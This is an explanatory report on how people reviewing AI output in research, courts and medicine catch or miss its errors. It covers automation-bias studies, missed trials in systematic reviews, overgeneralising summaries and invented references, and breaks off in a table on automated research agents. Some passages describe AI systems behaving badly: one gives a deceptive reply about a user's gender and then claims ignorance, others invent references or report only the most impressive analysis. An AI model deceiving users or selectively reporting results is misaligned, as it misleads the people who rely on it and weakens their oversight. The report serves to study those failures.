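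One of Palod and colleagues' results fits less well. The full trace helped participants recognise right answers, although the researchers had chosen problems that participants were unlikely to be able to verify. They may have been able to confirm a few steps of a correct solution, which would fit Fok and Weld's view that verifiability is a matter of degree. But if any improvement counts as a sign of partial verification, no experiment could prove the argument wrong. A fair test would measure how long people take to verify an answer with each kind of explanation, then check whether that time predicts how many errors they catch.

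Fok and Weld also limit their claim to individual decisions. A team might still learn where its pipeline tends to go wrong by reading traces from several failed runs, but it would need the execution logs to see choices the AI left out of those traces.

Some claims in a systematic review are much easier to verify than others. If the AI includes a trial and quotes the sentence showing that it measured blood pressure, a reviewer can confirm this in a minute. It is harder to verify that the review includes every eligible trial. That claim is like a variation on the maze in which the AI says which of three exits is nearest and draws only the route to that one. Fok and Weld expect this to be little help, because the person would still have to find the other two routes. Similarly, a reviewer who reads quotations from the included trials would not learn that the AI had wrongly excluded a large trial.

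Reviewers might miss a wrong exclusion even if the AI gives a reason for each one. The AI could explain that a trial's abstract doesn't mention blood pressure, and a reviewer could confirm that in seconds. But excluding the trial for this reason relies on the unstated assumption that a trial didn't measure blood pressure if its abstract doesn't mention it.

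## How AI recommendations change which errors people catch

A reviewer in an AI pipeline usually sees a recommendation, such as "exclude this trial", before deciding. People become more accurate when the recommendation is correct, but less accurate when it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, their average accuracy can stay level or rise while they catch fewer of its mistakes. The evidence comes from people judging AI behaviour, court filings, medical cases, teaching videos and film trivia, not from research teams at work.

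### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

An average hides this effect because it mixes two kinds of item. Let q₁ be the share of items people get right among those the AI gets right, and q₀ the share they get right among those the AI gets wrong. If the AI is wrong on a share e of all items, then

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × q₁ + e × q₀

The catch rate differs slightly from q₀ because q₀ includes only the errors that people would correct. A person can notice that the AI is wrong and still give a different wrong answer.

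Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used these measures on 35,613 judgements that 416 online workers made about 3,957 items from eight datasets. The workers decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe, or whether an AI's message was deceptive. The researchers chose tasks that AI models often get wrong, since otherwise people would have little to correct.

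Some raters worked unaided, and others had one of two kinds of AI help. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. It listed them in random order and didn't show how confident it was in each. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

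Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. The table converts the results for its list of answers into counts per 1,000 items.

| | Items | Unassisted groups right | Assisted groups right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 (76.3%) | 546 (83.6%) |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) |
| All items | 1,000 | 625 (62.5%) | 617 (61.7%) |

With the list, groups gave 48 more correct answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but people corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors, a drop from 12.7% to 7.1% of all items.

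The average was even more misleading with Gemini's smaller questions. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the robot tasks, without help, groups correctly refused 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's list and 84.9% with Gemini's questions. With help, they were more accurate on the safe plans.

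### How the help misled people

Offering alternatives seldom helped raters reject Sonnet's first choice when it was wrong, though that was the purpose of offering them. In the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

One item from that dataset shows how this can happen. A user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the AI chose "statistically less likely", which presumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no such information. All three unassisted raters called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's list included that reading, but also the argument that the AI had truthfully said it didn't know. Two of the three assisted raters accepted that argument.

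Gemini's questions were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the questions about cultures it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. In another case, three raters had to identify a Danish film director from several birth years. Gemini's own final answer was right, but raters saw only its partial answers. Each rater started from a different partial answer and arrived at a different wrong director. Breaking a task into intermediate steps can therefore create new ways to go wrong if the AI has already answered most of those steps.

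### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited people for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the others. But lower ability alone should have made the assisted raters worse on both kinds of item, and they did better on items the model got right.

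The scoring is also imperfect because "Sonnet wrong" refers to answers that Sonnet gave separately, which may differ from the advice a rater saw. The difference was greatest on a set of factual questions where the separately tested model could search the web but the assistant could not. Accuracy on those questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's list, probably in part because the advice was worse. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. The averages therefore depend heavily on which tasks the researchers included.

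### A better AI makes the loss harder to see

The model's error rate of 34.7% is far higher than a research team would accept. The formula shows what would happen with a more reliable model if Sonnet's list changed q₁ and q₀ by the same amounts. The top row of this table is observed, and the other two are hypothetical.

| AI's error rate | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | AI errors corrected per 1,000 items |
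|---|---|---|---|
| 34.7% | 62.5% | 61.7% | 127 without help, 71 with it |
| 20% | 68% | 71% | 73 without help, 41 with it |
| 5% | 74% | 80% | 18 without help, 10 with it |

People correct 44% fewer errors in every row, but when the AI's error rate is 5%, their accuracy rises by six points. Accepting every answer from that AI would already give 95% accuracy, so reviewers can improve on it only by correcting its errors, which they do less often when they see its recommendations. A team that measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the recommendations had improved its reviewing.

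Choosing better between human and AI answers when they disagree could in principle raise accuracy a lot. Always picking the right answer when either Sonnet or the unassisted group had it would give 78.0% accuracy. But when Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, even the best selection rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the people or only the model, whichever was more accurate.

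Models can be consistently wrong. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. Comparing two passes of the same model, as meta-pipe does at selection, would not flag errors like these. Using a different model as the second checker may help less than using a person. Unassisted groups of people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

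### A court study with a better result

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that people can work faster and more accurately with an AI's help. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued because the other side never responded. In debt cases, the court still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award.

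The researchers built an assistant that uses the case file to assess whether each of seven requirements is met and quotes the passages it relied on. Reviewers can click a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant.

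Students with the assistant were about 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt and 47% fewer when checking the date of the debtor's last payment.

Assisted students generally caught defects in the cases at least as often as unaided students did. Eighteen of the reviews involved a request for more money than the original complaint allowed. Unaided students spotted 61% of these and assisted students 94%, although overall accuracy on that requirement rose only from 90% to 91%. An almost unchanged average can hide an improvement as well as a loss. With so few defects, the exact size of this improvement is uncertain. The time limit may also have exaggerated it, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

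However, a defect in a case is different from an error by the assistant. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's errors but tended to accept some where unaided students would have answered correctly. These losses were few, and the gains from correct advice outweighed them.

#### Why the results differ

Much of the difference in average accuracy may come from how often the AI was right. The court assistant's accuracy averaged about 93% across the seven requirements, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet in the study by Shi and colleagues. If the effects of Sonnet's list carried over to an AI that was wrong only 7% of the time, the formula predicts a gain of about 5.6 points, close to the 5.3 in the court study. The match is partly luck, since the tasks and people differed, but it means that a gain of this size can occur even when the catch rate falls sharply. The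 gain is therefore weaker evidence for the court assistant than the fact that students still caught most of its mistakes.

The advice the law students received was also much easier to check. Each requirement had a narrow legal test, and a quotation from the case file could often settle it. If the assistant says the last payment was on 4 December 2022, a student can open the cited page and compare the date. Someone deciding whether an AI's message is deceptive has no such page to check. Consistent with this, the assistant saved the most time on requirements that would otherwise have required searching many pages.

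The students had also received training in the task and used an explicit checklist, with and without the assistant. Every assisted student got the quotations, so the study can't show how much the quotations contributed. The study lasted only four hours, and Worledge and colleagues warn that people could rely on the assistant too much after weeks or months of use. They plan a year-long study with the court that could test this.

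In the blood pressure review, confirming that a trial meets one written criterion is the task most like the court's. Judging whether the trials are similar enough to combine is more like judging deception, because a reviewer can't settle it with a single quotation.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors each answer 16 questions about skin conditions. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and they could change their own answers.

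The doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they used the advice depended strongly on whether they thought at least one citation supported it.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
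| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On questions that three doctors rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least two found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

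The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't vary the citations at random, and a doctor whom the AI had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. They had told the doctors to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, but that is hard to do.

A passage from a textbook usually needs more interpretation than a payment date in a case file, and so do some quotations in a systematic review. In the earlier example of a wrongly extracted figure, the AI could quote the results table accurately, and the quotation would seem to support the wrong figure.

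### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

In most of these studies the AI made its own mistakes, which may have been on harder questions. Researchers can avoid that problem by inserting the errors themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

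*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and evaluate AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

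Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in reasoning scores on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it.

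The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better with no AI. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that they might have, because wrong recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its starting level.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that were wrong in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other AI models. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly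 be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This result is encouraging, but the trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which ones helped. A traffic light based on other models would also miss any error that those models shared. This could seriously limit its use in a systematic review, where several models might wrongly exclude the same trial for the same reason.

#### How often wrong advice does harm

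A good tool would give doctors wrong advice in far fewer than half of cases. A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) suggests that harm can be rare when researchers don't add errors. In 0.6% of observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output, and only 0.2% of observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

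These figures are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, so they don't show that pathologists resisted wrong advice well. In the skin study, doctors gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, or 35%, but those 17 cases were only 2% of all 736 decisions. The 2% measures how much harm the tool does now, while the 35% indicates how well people would protect against its errors if it became less reliable, for instance because a team moved to an unfamiliar kind of trial.

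### Noticing an error and acting on it

Most of these studies record only people's answers, so they don't show whether someone missed the AI's error or noticed it and did nothing. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) separated these cases in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and counted 26 of these planted errors as valid. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted.

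The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Small errors may be the most likely to go unnoticed, which is a problem in research because a modest error in one trial's figure can still change a pooled estimate.

Experts seldom changed their own scores, whether the AI was right or wrong. They changed them in 21% of 312 judgements on planted errors and 17% of 960 judgements on correct AI scores. Only about 11 of the 312 moved away from the right answer and toward the planted error. The experts failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, but those errors rarely affected their own scores.

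Committing to a score before they saw the AI's probably protected them. In most research pipelines, the AI's figure comes first and goes into the analysis unless somebody changes it, so an error gets through if the reviewer misses it or notices something odd but leaves the figure alone. A log of doubts as well as changes would at least record what the reviewer noticed.

Reluctance to revise can also leave errors in place, because the AI was sometimes right where the experts were wrong. In a video about cell division, it flagged that the narrator had put DNA replication in the wrong phase, which none of the 12 experts had caught on their own. The experts' average error, measured against reference scores, fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. However, no comparison group scored the videos twice without AI, and the researcher who set the reference scores had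 seen the AI's comments.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether a trial qualifies should mark it as unclear, so that someone reads the full paper. AI advice may make people less likely to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

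In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The other experiments showed the same pattern. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people with AI were right on 9.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 75.9 for people with AI.

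Some people must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI when they would otherwise have given the right one. The number of right answers fell by two thirds, but it would have stayed the same if the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful, by paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one. In the last of these, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

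| Last experiment, with money at stake | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 39% | 34% | Loss of 0.7 cents |
| AI answer shown | 14% | 7% | 79% | Loss of 6.5 cents |

The last two columns follow from the reported shares. Money helped somewhat, since people who saw the AI's answers with no money at stake were right on only 7% of questions and declined 1%. When people had to request the advice, they asked for it less often if money was at stake. But even when every mistake cost them money, people with AI advice declined far less often than people without it.

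The stakes were tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test advice that is usually right. With such advice, declining less often would be partly justified, because people would have a good answer available. A research team is at risk in the few cases where the AI is wrong and the reviewer would otherwise have been unsure. The large trial that the AI wrongly excluded is a likely example, since a reviewer who saw only its abstract, without advice, might well have marked it as unclear. A team could look for this effect by comparing how often its reviewers choose "unclear" when the AI's verdict is visible and when it is hidden.

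## Why errors in AI summaries and literature reviews are hard to see

Someone who reads an AI's summary of 40 trials usually has only the summary, because it is meant to save them from reading the trials. Checking it fully would mean reading all 40, which would use up the time it saved. A recommendation to exclude a single trial is easier to check, because the reviewer can open that trial.

As in a reasoning trace, omissions in a summary are harder to find than false statements. A reader can check a false statement against its source, but to find an omission they have to search the original material for something the summary should have included.

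### Four errors the finished review would not show

Suppose the blood pressure review reports a fall of 6 millimetres, based on four trials of 500 patients each that found average falls of 7, 6, 6 and 5, and that the AI made one mistake at each stage. The last column gives the estimate after someone corrects the mistake in that row and those in the rows above, with each trial weighted by its number of patients.

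| Stage | What went wrong | What the report shows | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The AI didn't search a subscription database that lists another 500-patient trial, which found a fall of 1 | The number of records found | 5.0 |
| Screening | It excluded a 2,000-patient trial that found no effect, because the abstract doesn't mention blood pressure | The number of records excluded | 2.8 |
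| Extraction | It took the figure of 7 from patients who completed treatment, when the figure for everyone assigned was 4 | A fall of 7 in that trial | 2.4 |
| Synthesis | Every trial enrolled only people under 65, but the AI wrote that the drug works in "adults" | A clear conclusion | 2.4, for people under 65 |

Both 6 and 2.4 are believable effects for a blood pressure drug, so nothing in the report would make a doctor suspicious.

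How often AI misses relevant studies depends heavily on the tool. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of models that are now old. In the three that tested searching, AI missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* tested the commercial research assistant Elicit on four reviews. Elicit found as few as 25.5% of the relevant studies in one review, although it also found some eligible studies that the original searches had missed. The much better figure of 95% mentioned earlier comes from *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, whose authors include Elicit employees.

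A reader of a finished review can't tell which of these rates applies to it. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M library, says in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that AI gives a "false sense that everything has been searched", because the tools don't have access to every database.

Screening errors can be hard to spot even when the AI gives its reasons. In *Using GPT-4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 articles from a review of opioid policy. When the researchers tested its decisions, they found only one wrong exclusion, but the error was subtle and GPT-4 had given a reasonable justification for it. They estimated that a person would need about 30 working days to check all the exclusions at 20 seconds each. A person working at that speed might well accept the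 justification for the wrong exclusion.

### Trust in a synthesis that nobody has checked

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a review system with gates at the search strategy, paper selection and final report. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried a simplified review for about 15 minutes and then filled in a questionnaire.

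Respondents rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking" on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Twenty-two people (35%) answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust it more, though the correlation was weak (0.30). About 30% of self-described researchers reported high trust, compared with 43.5% of the others, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

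These answers don't show that a third of the participants would skip the checks. Islam and colleagues point out that some may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three mandatory approvals. The study recorded what participants said about trust, not whether they opened a source before approving anything. It also didn't measure the accuracy of CoSLR's reports, so it can't show whether the ratings were too high.

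About 70% of the same participants also wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand at stages such as screening and synthesis. But a person can sincerely want a checkpoint and still click through it without checking anything, and CoSLR requires only a single confirmation to pass each one.

### What people do when they check screening and extraction

Experiments on screening suggest that an AI's recommendation influences the person who makes the final decision. In *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 977 people judged whether abstracts belonged in a review. Some saw an AI recommendation in favor of the abstracts, some saw one against them, and others saw none. The recommendations consistently shifted decisions in all three populations tested, which were Western graduate students, Asian graduates and Western professionals. The name of a prestigious journal had much less influence.

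That influence helps when the AI is right, and at screening it may often be. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR kept more of the eligible studies than pairs of human reviewers did and rejected ineligible ones about as well (97.9% against 98.1%). But the test compared an AI working alone with people working without AI, so it did not measure how many of otto-SR's remaining mistakes a person would catch.

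#### Extraction in real reviews

The most realistic evidence on people checking an AI's data extraction comes from six systematic reviews that were already under way. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data from 63 studies. One team used the usual human-only method, while another used versions of Claude and had a person verify the output. Assessors who didn't know which method had produced the data then compared 9,341 items.

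| | AI, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of entered values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Share of available values captured | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. On this evidence, a team loses no accuracy by adopting it, and insisting on human-only extraction would be hard to justify.

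The last two rows show where the errors were. Someone who checked 100 values on the AI-assisted form would expect to find about one mistake and might conclude that the extraction was nearly perfect. Yet the team had missed about one in ten of the values it should have captured. Missed items were the most common error with both methods, so the problem isn't specific to AI, but a reviewer who checks only what is on the form won't find them. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found the same pattern in language models extracting data for meta-analyses, though prompts tailored to the task raised the share of information captured by up to 15%.

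The comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues measured the result after the human check, so it doesn't show what share of the errors the checkers caught. They may have corrected many errors or hardly any.

Results from other studies vary more. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the AI and a human reviewer together took under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a small randomised trial, found average times of 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Every answer was right in both conditions, but there were only 20 answers. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that only 72.9% of AI-assisted extractions were accurate and that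 about a quarter of the cost extractions were wrong. A team can't assume that an error rate measured on drug trials will hold for economic data.

Most of these tests used models that are now out of date. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a newer comparison planned by researchers in Canada. Two teams will extract data from 100 trials in children, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human check and the other using two people. The researchers will look for errors only where the teams disagree, so a mistake that both teams make, such as taking the same plausible figure from the wrong table, will count as agreement.

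#### Which extraction errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors to measure how often people catch them. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them by hand and included errors that language models often make.

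| Planted error | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Workers could find the first two kinds of error by checking the number and its labels against the table, but to find the third they had to work out whether it was the right kind of number. The wrong figure in the blood pressure review, which does appear in the trial's paper, is most like the third kind.

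Trained reviewers would probably do better than online workers. Everyone also saw the same ten tables, so one unusually hard table could have lowered the 31% a great deal. Still, the order makes sense, and it implies that an average catch rate will overstate how many errors a team catches if its AI makes mostly subtle mistakes.

Some obvious ways to improve the checking didn't work. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, and seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people more careful afterwards. Workers who had to supply the right value for each one they rejected made fewer rejections, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). Attitude mattered more, as people who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors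 than those who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures.

### Summaries that claim too much

The synthesis error in the blood pressure review changed only a few words. "The drug lowered blood pressure in people under 65" became "the drug lowers blood pressure in adults". The second sentence is shorter and easier to remember, and a reader who doesn't know who was in the trials has no reason to question it.

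In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles to measure how often the summaries broadened the conclusions. A summary might, for instance, turn a past-tense result into a general claim in the present tense, or a finding into advice. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Where human-written summaries were available, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

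Asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem and seemed to make it worse. A doctor deciding whether to treat an 80-year-old patient needs the words that the summary dropped, even though a present-tense conclusion is sometimes justified and a reader may understand that "lowers blood pressure" means "in trials like these".

The newest models in the study, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. The newer models in the study tended to generalise more than the older ones, so it isn't safe to assume that later models no longer have the problem.

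### How a low error rate can mislead

People often quote two reassuring error rates for AI summaries in medicine, 1.47% for hallucinations (invented or unsupported content) and 3.45% for omissions. Both come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), for which clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. The two rates have different denominators. The averages per note below are calculated from the study's counts.

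| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences affected | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Number the clinicians judged major | 84 | 286 |

The average note left out almost four things that the clinicians thought it should contain, even though the omission rate was only 3.45%. There were about two major omissions for every three notes, though some notes probably had several and others none. The figures combine 18 versions of the system, some much better than others, so they don't describe a particular product.

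A doctor checking these notes would read about 68 sentences, or more than two whole notes, for each hallucination. Nearly every sentence would be fine, and people monitor automation less when it is usually right. To find omissions, the doctor would have to read about 110 sentences of transcript per note, which might take as much work as writing the note.

A lower error rate is still better, as long as people don't respond by reading much more AI output and checking it much less. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the number of errors that escape as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p the chance that one contains an error, and d the chance that a reviewer detects it. If a team reads 100 summaries, 4% of which contain a serious error, and its reviewers detect half of the errors, two escape on average. If a better model halves the error rate, but the team now reads 400 summaries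 and detects only a fifth of the errors, an average of 6.4 escape. The team finds an average of 1.6 errors, compared with two before, so its records will look slightly better. Naito's model is theoretical, and these values are invented.

### Invented references that passed peer review

Papers with invented references have passed peer review at leading computer science conferences. These errors should be among the easiest to catch, because the reference is on the page and anyone can look it up in a minute.

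| Venue | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference | 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers |
| Three language-technology conferences, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 300 papers with at least one |
| Computing education | 30 invented references in 14 papers |

The NeurIPS figures come from *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, found the references by scanning 4,841 papers and having people check what its software flagged. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined the language-technology papers, including those from workshops, where reviewing may be less strict. Half of the affected papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, and more than 100 of those were in its main programme or companion volume, Findings.

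*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative count of fabricated references in computing education. The researchers started with 464 suspicious references and kept only those they could show to be fabricated. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In one case the title and venue were real but every listed author was wrong. The listed authors were all well known in the field, so a reviewer who recognised their names might have found the reference more convincing.

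Counts of invented references depend on how much proof is required. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and a security conference in 2025 had at least two "likely" invented references, several times the share that GPTZero confirmed.

At GPTZero's rate, a reviewer who looked up every reference would check about 90 papers before finding an affected one. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably spend it on the paper's methods instead. An invented reference doesn't prove that the findings are wrong, but it suggests that the authors never opened the work they cited. If the authors and at least three reviewers can miss an error that takes a minute to expose, they are much more likely to miss an omitted trial, which isn't on the page at all.

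### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, argue that AI can mislead scientists even when its output is accurate. In *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, a Scientific American interview about their 2024 *Nature* paper, Crockett warns of scientists "producing more while understanding less".

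Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people mistake the knowledge in a source they rely on for their own understanding. A team leader who reads a fluent report on 40 trials may feel they know the trials. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists mistake the questions AI can answer for all the questions worth asking. In the illusion of objectivity, they assume an AI has no point of view, or that it represents every point of view.

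The evidence for the first is the most direct. Messeri and Crockett's paper cites research in which people who used a search engine came to believe they knew things they could only look up, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated how well they understood the topic. The other two are mainly warnings about where science could go, and the interview includes no data on how common they are among researchers.

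A sceptic could reply that scientists have always depended on work they didn't do themselves. Few doctors read the trials behind a human-written review, and those reviews have gaps too. Human-only teams missed slightly more data than AI-assisted ones in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, and Elicit found some studies that the human searches had missed. If the AI's review is more complete, a reader who trusts it will be less mistaken than one who trusts the human version.

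Messeri and Crockett would probably attribute the difficulty of seeing these errors to what they call monocultures. Just as one disease can destroy a farm's only crop, one AI model's mistake can recur throughout a scientific field that relies on it. Two human teams reviewing the same drug may each miss a trial, but often a different one, so a reader who compares their reviews may notice the omissions. Beck and colleagues cite a study of text labelling that fits this concern. People who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while the errors of people working without suggestions were more random. If two teams use the same model and it excludes the same large trial both times, their reviews will agree, and readers may take the agreement as confirmation.

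## Which errors a check of the final output misses

A reader can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but other errors aren't visible in the final output. If an AI runs an analysis five ways and reports only the most impressive result, the conclusion can be wrong even if every sentence of the report is accurate. Careful readers won't notice, because the report doesn't mention the other four analyses.

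In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such errors in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper without human help.

### Four faults in automated research

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit a model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and measure the chosen version on the test set. The test score is a fair measure only if the test data did not influence the earlier choices.

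| Fault | What it means | What Luo and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | Testing a method on easy or unrepresentative datasets | One system favoured easy datasets, and the other usually took the first four on the list |
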